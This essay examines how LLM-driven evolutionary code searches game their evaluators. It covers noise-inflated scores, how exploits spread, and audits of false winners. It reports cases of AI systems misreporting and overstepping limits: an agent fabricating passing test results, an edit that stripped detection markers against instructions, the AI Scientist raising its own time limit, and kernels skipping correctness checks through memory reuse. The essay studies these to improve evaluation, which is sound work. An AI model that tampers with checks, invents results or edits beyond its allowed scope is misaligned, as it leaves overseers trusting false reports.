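Suppose that a search produces 80 agents and that none is better than any other. Each truly solves 40% of tasks, and the evaluator tests each on 50. The standard error of a score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the best-looking agent should score about 57%. On new tasks it would go back to 40%. The search would appear to have gained 17 points without improving anything.

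The table gives the expected top score for other numbers of agents and tasks, again with a true success rate of 40%:

| Tasks per agent | 10 agents | 80 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 57% | 62% |
| 200 | 45% | 48% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 44% | 45% |

These figures are calculated as if every result were an independent draw. If all the agents face the same tasks and tend to solve the same ones, their scores differ less by chance and the inflation is smaller.

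Candidates that score well by luck have more children. The children are scored afresh and don't inherit the luck, so the selection and transmission terms for luck in the Price equation cancel, and the search has only wasted effort. Two things can still do lasting damage. If the archive never retests a lucky candidate, the search keeps choosing it as a parent because of its inflated score and may return it as the final result. A candidate may also score well because its text or code happens to suit those particular tasks, and its children do inherit that fit.

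Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found such inflation in searches for agent scaffolds. The agents solved competition mathematics problems with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Three search methods chose scaffolds by their accuracy over three runs through the 2024 competition problems. On the 2025 problems, the accuracy of every chosen scaffold fell by more than 10%. A hand-designed scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5% and scored higher than all of them. The 2025 problems were probably harder, but that should have affected both kinds of scaffold. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower when retested on the 2024 problems with ten runs than they had during the search.

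Visible test cases can mislead a search even when each measurement is precise. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for past AtCoder programming contests on the private tests the judges had used. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had risen.

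### Where to spend the tests

Testing every candidate more thoroughly would reduce the role of luck, but running an agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (October 2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues studied how to divide a limited number of tests. They point out that a search uses scores both to guide the next edits and to choose the final winner, and that choosing the winner requires more precise scores.

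The experiments used ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, with 80 proposed scaffolds per run and 300 questions for testing them. The scaffolds answered questions from HotpotQA, HoVer, IFBench and DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting or arithmetic. Candidates remained poor when the search received no scores, but when it tested each candidate on a random half of the questions, they were nearly as good as those found with full testing.

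Giving every candidate the same questions also helps. Suppose two agents each solve 40% of questions, and their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.75. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 8.9 points if each answers a different set of 60 questions, but 4.5 points if both answer the same 60, because a hard question lowers both scores.

Luo and colleagues combined these findings in a method called EvalAlloc:

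1. Test the first ten candidates on all 300 questions, and find the questions that best separate good candidates from bad ones.
2. Test each later candidate on 60 questions, 54 of which are the same for all of them. A statistical model estimates the score on the full set.
3. After the search, retest the candidates in four rounds on 30, 60, 120 and finally all 300 questions, cutting the field to 30, 15, 8 and then one.

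The table compares EvalAlloc with full testing. The scores are averages over the four benchmarks on held-out questions, and the cost is a share of what it would take to test every proposal on every question:

| Search system | Full testing | Cost | EvalAlloc | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 69.7 | 84% | 70.8 | 44% |
| AdaEvolve | 70.9 | 99% | 72.3 | 46% |

Leaving out the final rounds lowered the ShinkaEvolve score by 1.7 points. EvalAlloc's lead over full testing could be chance, since there were only three runs per setting, so the saving is better supported than the lead. The saving with ShinkaEvolve was smaller when measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), because better scaffolds tend to use more text per question.

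Running more tests reduces errors that average out over many questions, but it doesn't correct the score of a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, because the flaw inflates that score every time.

### How an exploit spreads

Suppose that one of 40 candidates has found an exploit and scores five times as much as each of the others. Each generation replaces the last, parents have children in proportion to their scores, and for now children are exact copies. After t generations, there are on average 5^t copies of the exploit for every 39 honest candidates, so its share of the population is

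5^t / (5^t + 39)

After four generations this share is 625/664, or about 94%. A candidate that was really 10% better than the rest would need 39 generations to reach half the population. Selection therefore spreads a large scoring error much faster than a modest improvement.

In practice, some edits will break the exploit. If one edit in five breaks it, its share levels off at 75%. If four in five break it, it can't spread at all, even though it scores five times as high. An exploit that is easy to preserve, such as a single line that skips most of the work, is therefore more dangerous than a fragile one.

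Islands limit the spread for as long as they remain separate. The table compares one population of 40 with four islands of ten, again with exact copying:

| Generation | One population | The exploit's island | Four islands together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 11% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 39% | 74% | 18% |
| 3 | 76% | 93% | 23% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% | 25% |

The exploit takes over its own island sooner than it would take over one large population, because there are fewer programs to displace. The other three islands have no copies until one migrates there, and then the exploit can take over each just as quickly. High-scoring programs are usually favoured for migration, so the exploit is likely to be among the first to move. Some systems also reset failing islands. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), for example, uses a language model to help choose replacements from 15 candidates.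 If those candidates are selected for high scores, a reset can copy the exploit to a new island.

An archive helps by keeping candidates that don't exploit flaws in the score and would otherwise disappear. If a MAP-Elites grid has 40 occupied cells and each is equally likely to supply the parent, an exploit in one cell is chosen only 2.5% of the time, however high its score, until its descendants enter other cells. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces an agent's chance of selection as it has more children, but each child starts with none, so this does little to slow a whole lineage. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* rejects near-duplicates, which should block close copies of an exploit, though the same exploit in differently written code might pass.

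Islands and archives help keep the candidates varied, but they do less to protect the final result from flaws in the score. Most systems return the highest-scoring candidate, so a single candidate that exploits a flaw can be selected even if the exploit never spread to others.

### An audit of 600 searches

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an October 2026 study by IBM researchers, found both the spread and the false winners in real searches. The researchers ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on every one of five tasks, for a total of 600 runs. Each run used GPT-5 Mini and had 200 iterations.

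One task was to schedule database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). Each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions each. The evaluator checked schedules for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297. Its total time was 46, for a score of 21,277. The best program that scheduled all 300 had a total time of 227 and scored 4,386.

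The researchers reran the best programs from the searches on this task and on Cloudcast, in which a program plans how to send data to several cloud locations cheaply. For PRISM, in which a program allocates work to servers that run language models, the existing records showed how many requests each program had handled. The table shows what the evaluators accepted:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the comparison |
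|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstated their own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's advantage fell from 1.08 times to 1.05 times |
| Cloudcast | Plans that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Almost none |
| PRISM | Programs that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a filter had removed them |
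| Circle packing and Heilbronn | No invalid results | 0 of 120 for each task | None |

The false prices on Cloudcast were the hardest to find. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from connection data that the program had submitted, not from the real network. The plans delivered everything, so they passed a delivery check, and rerunning them gave the same false price. The researchers caught the false prices only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. The two mathematical tasks had no such cases, because their evaluators check the output directly.

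In the worst transaction-scheduling run, where the top 69 distinct programs all shared the exploit, more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score, as the copying model predicts. Over all the runs, though, the exploits were rare. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the program that scheduled only three transactions. A random three of those runs would have had a 15% chance of including it, and a random ten would have had a 44% chance. With all 40, it was certain to be the winner. Doing more runs and keeping the highest score is therefore an efficient way to find flaws in an evaluator, but if nobody examines the winner, those flaws can be reported as results.

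### How much evolution adds

The IBM study mainly tested whether evolution is worth the tokens it uses. Researchers often compare evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes thousands of programs from scratch and the evaluator picks the best. They usually give both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the parent and other programs from the archive, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets roughly six times as many attempts.

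This table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's at equal tokens, after the removal of the exploits. A value of 1.05 means that evolution was 5% ahead:

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

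Only on Heilbronn was evolution ahead by more than 5%.

The result comes from only five tasks, which is a small sample. The comparison also stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the independent samples ran out. It therefore uses only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. At that point sampling had nearly levelled off and evolution was still improving, so evolution's lead would probably grow with a larger budget.

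The size of evolution's lead also depends on the model. Results on the two mathematical tasks were similar with Claude Haiku 4.5. On the other three tasks, evolution's average lead was much larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 30%, and was 53–59% on Cloudcast. The small margins in the main comparison are therefore partly due to the use of GPT-5 Mini.

The same researchers had already questioned published rankings in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which examined how the ranking changes with the number of runs. It used the same three systems, five tasks and number of runs as the token study, so it is not independent support for that study. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last on average with one run and first with 40. The best run length also varied by system. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs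 of 22.

Some of these rankings include exploits. Oved and colleagues kept every program that the official evaluator accepted, so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve therefore ranked first with a program that scheduled only three of 300 transactions. OpenEvolve ranked second with one that scheduled about 255, and EvoX ranked last with one that scheduled all 300. AdaEvolve appeared to need only 40 iterations per run on this task, probably because it found the exploit early. EvoX may have ranked first on Cloudcast partly because of the program with the false price, which the later audit found.

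Gideoni and colleagues provide more independent evidence, though one of them works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The counts are uncertain because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, but a search with no preference for high-scoring parents did about as well as one that favors them.

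How people set up a problem may matter more than how they select candidates. On one inequality, every method lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

Other results favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Independent prompting improved little after its first attempts, while three evolutionary versions kept improving up to the limit of 64 proposals. All the methods were compared at the same number of proposals, but the evolutionary versions probably used more tokens.

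*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly asks for edits to the best verified program, without keeping a population or an archive. In the paper's tests, this worked better than repeated sampling. The evidence suggests that building on a good program helps on some tasks, while more elaborate rules for parents and islands often add little. But a search that always edits the best program depends heavily on verification, because an exploit that passed would immediately become the only parent.

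### Gaming in longer searches

If the easy improvements run out before the exploits do, longer searches should contain more gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), from the company Weco AI, tested this on agents that improve a program step by step. Such agents need not maintain a population, but these kept a tree of earlier versions and chose from it by score, so the selection was similar to that in evolutionary search.

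Each task had a visible proxy score and a hidden, more realistic test. In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agent had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. The proxy score measured the speed of the operation on its own, and the hidden test measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of AtCoder contest problems, the proxy score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run.

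In 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the proxy score improved but the hidden test score did not. The problem grew as the search went on. On Kernel-Bench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

The researchers call all of these cases reward hacking, including ordinary overfitting to a few test cases and a kernel that is truly faster but accounts for too little of the training time to matter. The figures therefore measure how often the proxy score misled the search, not how often a program exploited a flaw.

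The researchers also tried self-critique, in which a model reviews the history of the search and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. The review became part of later prompts and did not change the score. The table shows how often gains were only in the proxy:

| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
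| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and there is no obvious reason why. Reviewing each new best score helped most on one benchmark and did the most harm on the other, so a team that had only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

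The same team later tested coding agents on 30 larger projects, such as a database or an operating system kernel, in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between the two scores, and the worst gaps often grew. Keeping the best-scoring version helped in some settings, but with OpenAI's Codex agent it gave the largest gap of the three search methods. Unfinished work can also produce a gap, so the gap is not a pure measure of gaming.

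Gaming can become less common during selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that selected agents by a numerical grade that didn't measure gaming. The researchers then tested successive agents in the winning lineage on kernel tasks from outside the search, and the later agents gamed those tasks less often. Under the Price equation, gaming can fall if agents that game more tend to score lower, or if the model's edits tend to remove the behavior. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, or which edits were responsible.

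### Copying from examples in the prompt

In the copying model, an exploit passes only from parent to child. But many of these systems also put other high-scoring programs in the prompt as examples, and the language model might copy an exploit from one of them.

Experiments with teams of agents provide evidence of such copying. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only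 honest work.

Labelling a cheat as accepted affected how often agents copied it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision. The effect also varied by model. After seeing a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

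Exploits may spread in the same way through the examples in an evolutionary search, but this is an inference, because Vaid studied teams rather than evolutionary systems. Two of his experiments were closer to the situation of a model making edits. When lone agents saw a working cheat as a piece of code with no author, 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60, a much smaller effect than in teams. When the accepted cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it.

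An evolutionary prompt partly resembles the second case because it shows earlier programs with their scores, and a high score works much like a mark of acceptance. The prompt may also lack a rule against exploits, whereas Vaid's instructions always included one. If the inference is right, an exploit could enter an exploit-free lineage without replacing any of its members. Islands would prevent this only if each island's examples came from its own programs.

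Rejecting an exploit might not be enough either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see the code, nearly always marked as rejected, and it cheated in 59 of 172 cases. If a search gives an exploit a score of zero but leaves it in the prompt as an example of failure, the model might still learn to use it.

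## Recorded cases of candidates gaming their evaluator

The IBM researchers found exploits by rerunning the winning programs and checking their output. People found other recorded cases less systematically, when a score looked too good or someone read the code. The cases differ mainly in which part of the evaluator failed.

### Tampering with the measurement

Zhang and colleagues recorded a case in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they used to work on a fault in the system's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of a task grew long, the model sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote made-up calls and results as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none. Sakana AI notes that the agent later read this log and so treated its changes as tested.

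To detect invented tool calls, the researchers made the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitates the log copies the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text reveals an invented call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point per task for a log without invented calls, and a second point if the model had also used a tool every time the agent called the model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

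The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the average of two tasks with full marks and one with a single point. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later versions deleted tool calls from the model's text when no tool had run. This removes evidence of the fault, but it also prevents the agent from relying on a false test result. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution, not gaming.

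Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the original agent. The important change, slightly simplified, was:

```
before:  record.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name})
after:   record.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name}})
```

The new record contained no markers, so the model's imitations of it didn't either. The checking code therefore found nothing, although the model could still invent tool calls. The instructions had told the agent not to change the markers.

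A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have mistaken it for routine cleanup. The researchers caught it because the archive keeps every edit in a lineage. If they had selected on score alone, they would have chosen this agent over agent 96, which came second.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents in this run. They report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no figures. Hiding the checking code could not prevent gaming completely, because the markers were in code that the agents were free to edit.

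*Progress over Points* reports a similar problem in a search for faster ways to train a language model. Each program had to reach a target loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, as quickly as possible. Some programs changed the function that calculates the loss. The evaluator now inserts its own loss function into each program it runs and fixes the training and test data. The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record.

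FunSearch's evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer. Alex Novikov, one of the system's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that one program found that answer in the computer's memory and altered it to be easier to match. Other programs changed their input data or variables shared with the rest of the code. Novikov suspects that searches over code are especially prone to gaming, because a program can interfere with the environment that runs it.

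### Missing checks on the output

An intact evaluator can also fail to check something its designers took for granted, as when the transaction-scheduling evaluator did not check for missing transactions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar omission in CacheCraft, a system that used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need.

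While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache*. With a long prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. CacheCraft evolved policies for deciding which tokens to keep. A policy gives each token a score and then selects the best k, where k is the number that fits the memory limit. The selection step was one line of Python:

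```
correct:  return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
evolved:  return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

`argpartition` reorders the token positions so that those of the k highest-scoring tokens come last. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only those k. Suppose five tokens in positions 0 to 4 have scores of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 4, and k is 2. The function might return positions 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, and the slice would keep 3 and 1. Without the slice, the policy keeps all five tokens.

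The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions with the reduced cache. It didn't check that the cache had become smaller. In two of four searches, the winning policy lacked the slice and scored 95.6, almost the same as a model with its full cache. The researchers found this suspicious, counted the tokens and discovered that both policies were keeping everything. They then restored the slice and tested both again:

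| Policy | Share of the cache kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 95.7 |
| Both evolved policies, as first reported | 100% | 95.6 |
| First evolved policy, corrected | 12% | 68.2 |
| Second evolved policy, corrected | 12% | 27.0 |
| Best existing method in the comparison | 12% | 70.6 |
| The policy the researchers finally published | 12% | 84.6 |

The exploit had also hidden how bad the second policy was. When a policy keeps every token, its ranking has no effect, so selection can't favor a good ranking over a poor one.

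After these runs, the evaluator required such a policy to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats. It now rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

### Edits outside the permitted region

The same exploit appeared in a longer CacheCraft search, in code the model was not supposed to change. Poudel and colleagues had limited the editable region to the scoring formula, and a comment in the file marked the selection step as outside it. After 1,073 of 1,500 iterations, the leading program scored 90.7, close to the published policy's 91.2, while discarding 83% of the cache. By iteration 1,264, a new leader had scored 95.6 after an edit rewrote the selection step and removed the slice.

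OpenEvolve marks its editable regions with comment lines, as AlphaEvolve does, but in the version used here, the code for applying edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same search, another edit outside the region had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five.

The search did not keep the legitimate leading candidate from iteration 1,073, so the researchers went back to it themselves and reported it as the result of the run, discarding the later winner. They also proposed a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted region.

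*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to improve computer systems, describes two tasks on which candidates exploited incomplete checks. On one, candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and received high scores without doing the full job. The other involved a language model made up of many specialised parts, called experts, whose work has to be spread evenly over the available hardware. One candidate achieved an even spread by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero.

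FunSearch's programs exploited weaknesses in the checks on the type and form of their output. Some returned complex numbers to scoring code that expected ordinary ones, and others returned lists of identical vectors that triggered an unusual case in the scoring function.

### A faulty correctness check

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, searched for faster kernels for Nvidia graphics chips. A language model wrote and improved code to replace standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. Sakana AI said the kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch operations they replaced.

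Within a day or so, programmers outside Sakana AI had run some of the published kernels. One kernel, listed as about 150 times faster, was about three times slower. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

The exploit appears to have worked by reusing memory. The evaluator first ran the PyTorch operation, which left the correct answer in the chip's memory. The kernel then received the same block of memory for its output. If it wrote nothing there, the evaluator read the old answer and accepted it. The kernel could therefore pass while doing little or no work, which made it fast.

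Sakana AI withdrew the affected speedups, strengthened its evaluator and began revising the paper. The false results were public before anyone found the fault, and outsiders could find it only because the company had released the code. A 150-fold speedup might have prompted a closer look before publication, but the evaluator had marked the output as correct.

### Lenient numerical verifiers

Many checks on mathematical results use rounded decimal numbers, so the verifier must allow a margin of error. AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited this margin in some of the problems that Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner gave it for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

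Tao described one case in a blog post in November 2025. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it, but the verifier accepted distances that agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve produced polygons with many of their corners in almost the same place.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the verifier treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than 10⁻⁹. Four corners lie within 10⁻¹² of one another, and another four form an equally tight cluster some distance away. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any point to two corners in the same cluster differ by at most 10⁻¹², so the verifier treats each corner as equidistant from all four corners in the other cluster. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help, because the search could move the points even closer together.

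As a remedy, Tao describes calculating with exact numbers, or with intervals certain to contain the true value, and scoring the worst case. He notes that designing a verifier that candidates can't exploit takes significant human work.

Checking too few points leaves a similar gap. If a function must be positive everywhere but the verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a candidate can dip below zero between those points and still pass. Such a candidate may be a useful approximation, but it doesn't prove the mathematical result.

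### Fooled judges

When no exact test exists, the evaluator may be a trained model. Rainbow Teaming's proxy score was originally a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt had made the target model respond unsafely. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found prompts that confused both the classifier and the target model. The text was so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring each one separately, which proved harder to fool.

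A judge's errors can also make the candidates look more varied than they are. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, keeps them in a MAP-Elites archive, sorted into cells by the skills each puzzle requires. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels them with up to ten skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the writing model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The labelling model repeated those lists, so simple, unrelated scripts filled cells meant for difficult puzzles. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

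The ACES case shows that a MAP-Elites grid can confine exploits only if it sorts programs correctly. Code length is easy to measure reliably, but candidates can game a model's classification of what a program does, just as they can game a score.

### The same gaps before language models

Lehman and colleagues collected similar cases from searches that used random edits. Several involved GenProg, which repairs a faulty program by mutating it and favouring versions that pass more tests. This table matches some of the older cases with newer ones:

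| Gap | Random edits | Edits by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer was within the program's reach | GenProg: a program deleted the files containing the target output, and every candidate then received a perfect score | FunSearch: a program altered the correct answer in memory |
| The evaluator didn't check that the output was complete or the right size | GenProg: an empty list counted as sorted | CacheCraft: a full cache counted as compressed |
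| The limit on computing could be avoided | GenProg: programs slept forever, which used no processor time | The AI Scientist, an automated research system: after running out of time, it raised its own limit from two hours to four |
| The arithmetic was inexact | Aircraft brakes: forces too large for the computer to store became zero, which counted as a gentle landing | AlphaEvolve: almost identical points counted as equidistant |

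The AI Scientist changed a limit in the code that ran its experiments, so the edit belongs in the comparison even though the system is not an evolutionary search.

In another early case, the candidates behaved differently during the test than outside it. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose.

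The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their real speed. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range as the normal ones. This helped, but some organisms began to perform speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds during normal operation and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

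No language model was involved, and nothing in the organisms could represent the idea of a test. Mutants that happened to copy themselves slowly under the test conditions survived, and their descendants inherited the trait. An evaluator that always runs candidates under recognisable conditions can therefore select for candidates that behave differently elsewhere, even when no model reasons about being tested.

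Some results that look like exploits are valid. For one logic problem, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. He expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution gave the right answer in every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it also relied on the order in which the software applied them.

### What collected cases can show about frequency

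Both collections give a strong impression that gaming is common. Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI.

Neither collection can measure how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". Many of the 32 are not about gaming, because one of the paper's four categories covers valid solutions that exceeded expectations and another covers similarities with living organisms. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, of which 16 are new and come directly from the researchers involved, while the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. Some of the 26 describe successes, such as AlphaGo's famous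 moves in Go.

In both cases, nobody counted the searches in which nothing unusual happened. People are also more likely to remember and submit a strange story than an ordinary one, which makes gaming look more common than it is. But nobody can submit an exploit they never noticed, which has the opposite effect.

Suppose researchers run 100 searches, and 40 of the evaluators have a gap that a candidate could exploit. Candidates exploit the gap in 20 of those searches. The researchers notice five of these cases and report all five. Someone who reads the five reports doesn't know that there were 100 searches, and can't tell whether five or 20 of them produced a gamed result.

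A more capable search also finds more of the gaps in an evaluator. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as success. Earlier methods tested in the same environment had not found the trick. An evaluator that has worked for years may therefore fail when researchers switch to a stronger model.

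The collections give some support to Dharna and colleagues' argument that language models make gaming worse, but they don't establish it. They show that language models can exploit gaps that random edits would rarely reach, such as a judge's tendency to accept claims made in a comment. To show that gaming has become more frequent, researchers would need to run old and new methods against the same evaluators and count the cases of gaming.

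*EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how often models game their evaluator when they have the opportunity. It uses programming problems modified to make gaming possible, and detects gaming with held-out tests, language-model judges, a check for edited test files and human review. Because every problem has an exploitable gap by design, the benchmark can't show how many ordinary evaluators have such gaps.

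The IBM audit comes closer to measuring how often evolutionary search produces exploits, because it counted them across hundreds of runs. But the share of runs with exploits varied so much between its five tasks that an average would be of little use for predicting the rate with another evaluator.

A single well-documented anecdote is enough to show that a particular kind of gap exists in evaluators. Experienced researchers wrote most of the evaluators in these cases, often for problems they knew well, and still left gaps that their searches found. The same kinds of gap recur across decades and very different methods.

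### Whether "cheating" is the right word

Descriptions of these cases often use words that imply misconduct. Lehman and colleagues call the program that deleted the target files "rogue", although they also say that evolution lacks foresight and intention. GenProg's edits are random with respect to the task, and no part of the search was given a rule against changing the files. The deletion was an accident that received a high score, so calling it "cheating" is at most a metaphor.

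The Darwin Gödel Machine's case is different because the model had written instructions not to change the markers, and its edit removed them. This broke the rule regardless of the model's intent, but it is harder to establish whether the model was trying to deceive the detector.

Gaming became more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, which is the strongest evidence that it might have been deliberate. If careless editing were the only cause, seeing that code should have made little difference. But it's impossible to judge the size of the effect without figures, and agents may also edit code they can see more often for innocent reasons.

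The published edit is weaker evidence. The agent that made it could not see how the detector worked, and programmers also replace text markers with structured records for ordinary reasons. The model may have overlooked one instruction among many, though selection would have rewarded the edit whether or not it was deliberate.

The CacheCraft case is even less clear. Poudel and colleagues write in one place that the prompt never told the model that any part of the file was off limits, but elsewhere they describe a prompt that asked for changes to the marked region. The file also contained a comment about the restriction. The model was a fairly small open one, and its reasoning was switched off during the long run. Leaving out a slice is also an easy programming mistake.

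The same mistake produced the winner in three separate searches, and selection is a simpler explanation for this than strategy. Each search tried hundreds of edits or more, and a missing slice raised the score almost to the maximum, so a rare mistake had to occur only once to take the lead.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving a model the same code and instructions many times, without any selection, and counting how often it makes the forbidden edit. They could then repeat the test with a version of the task in which that edit would not raise the score. If the model made the edit equally often in both versions, carelessness would be the better explanation, but if it did so mainly when the score would rise, it would be responding to the incentive.

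A written rule against tampering with the evaluator has no effect on random edits, but it may make a language model less likely to tamper. Even so, a search gives the model many opportunities to break the rule. If it does so in one edit out of 200, the chance of at least one violation is about 53% in a search of 150 edits and more than 99.9% in a search of 1,500.

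## When the system writes its own tests

In the recorded cases of gaming, people wrote the evaluator and candidates exploited its gaps. Even Hyperagents, whose agents can rewrite their own improvement procedure, does not let them change the evaluator. In some other systems, the agent edits both its *policy*, the program that does the task, and the tests used to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one.

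### Why agents write tests

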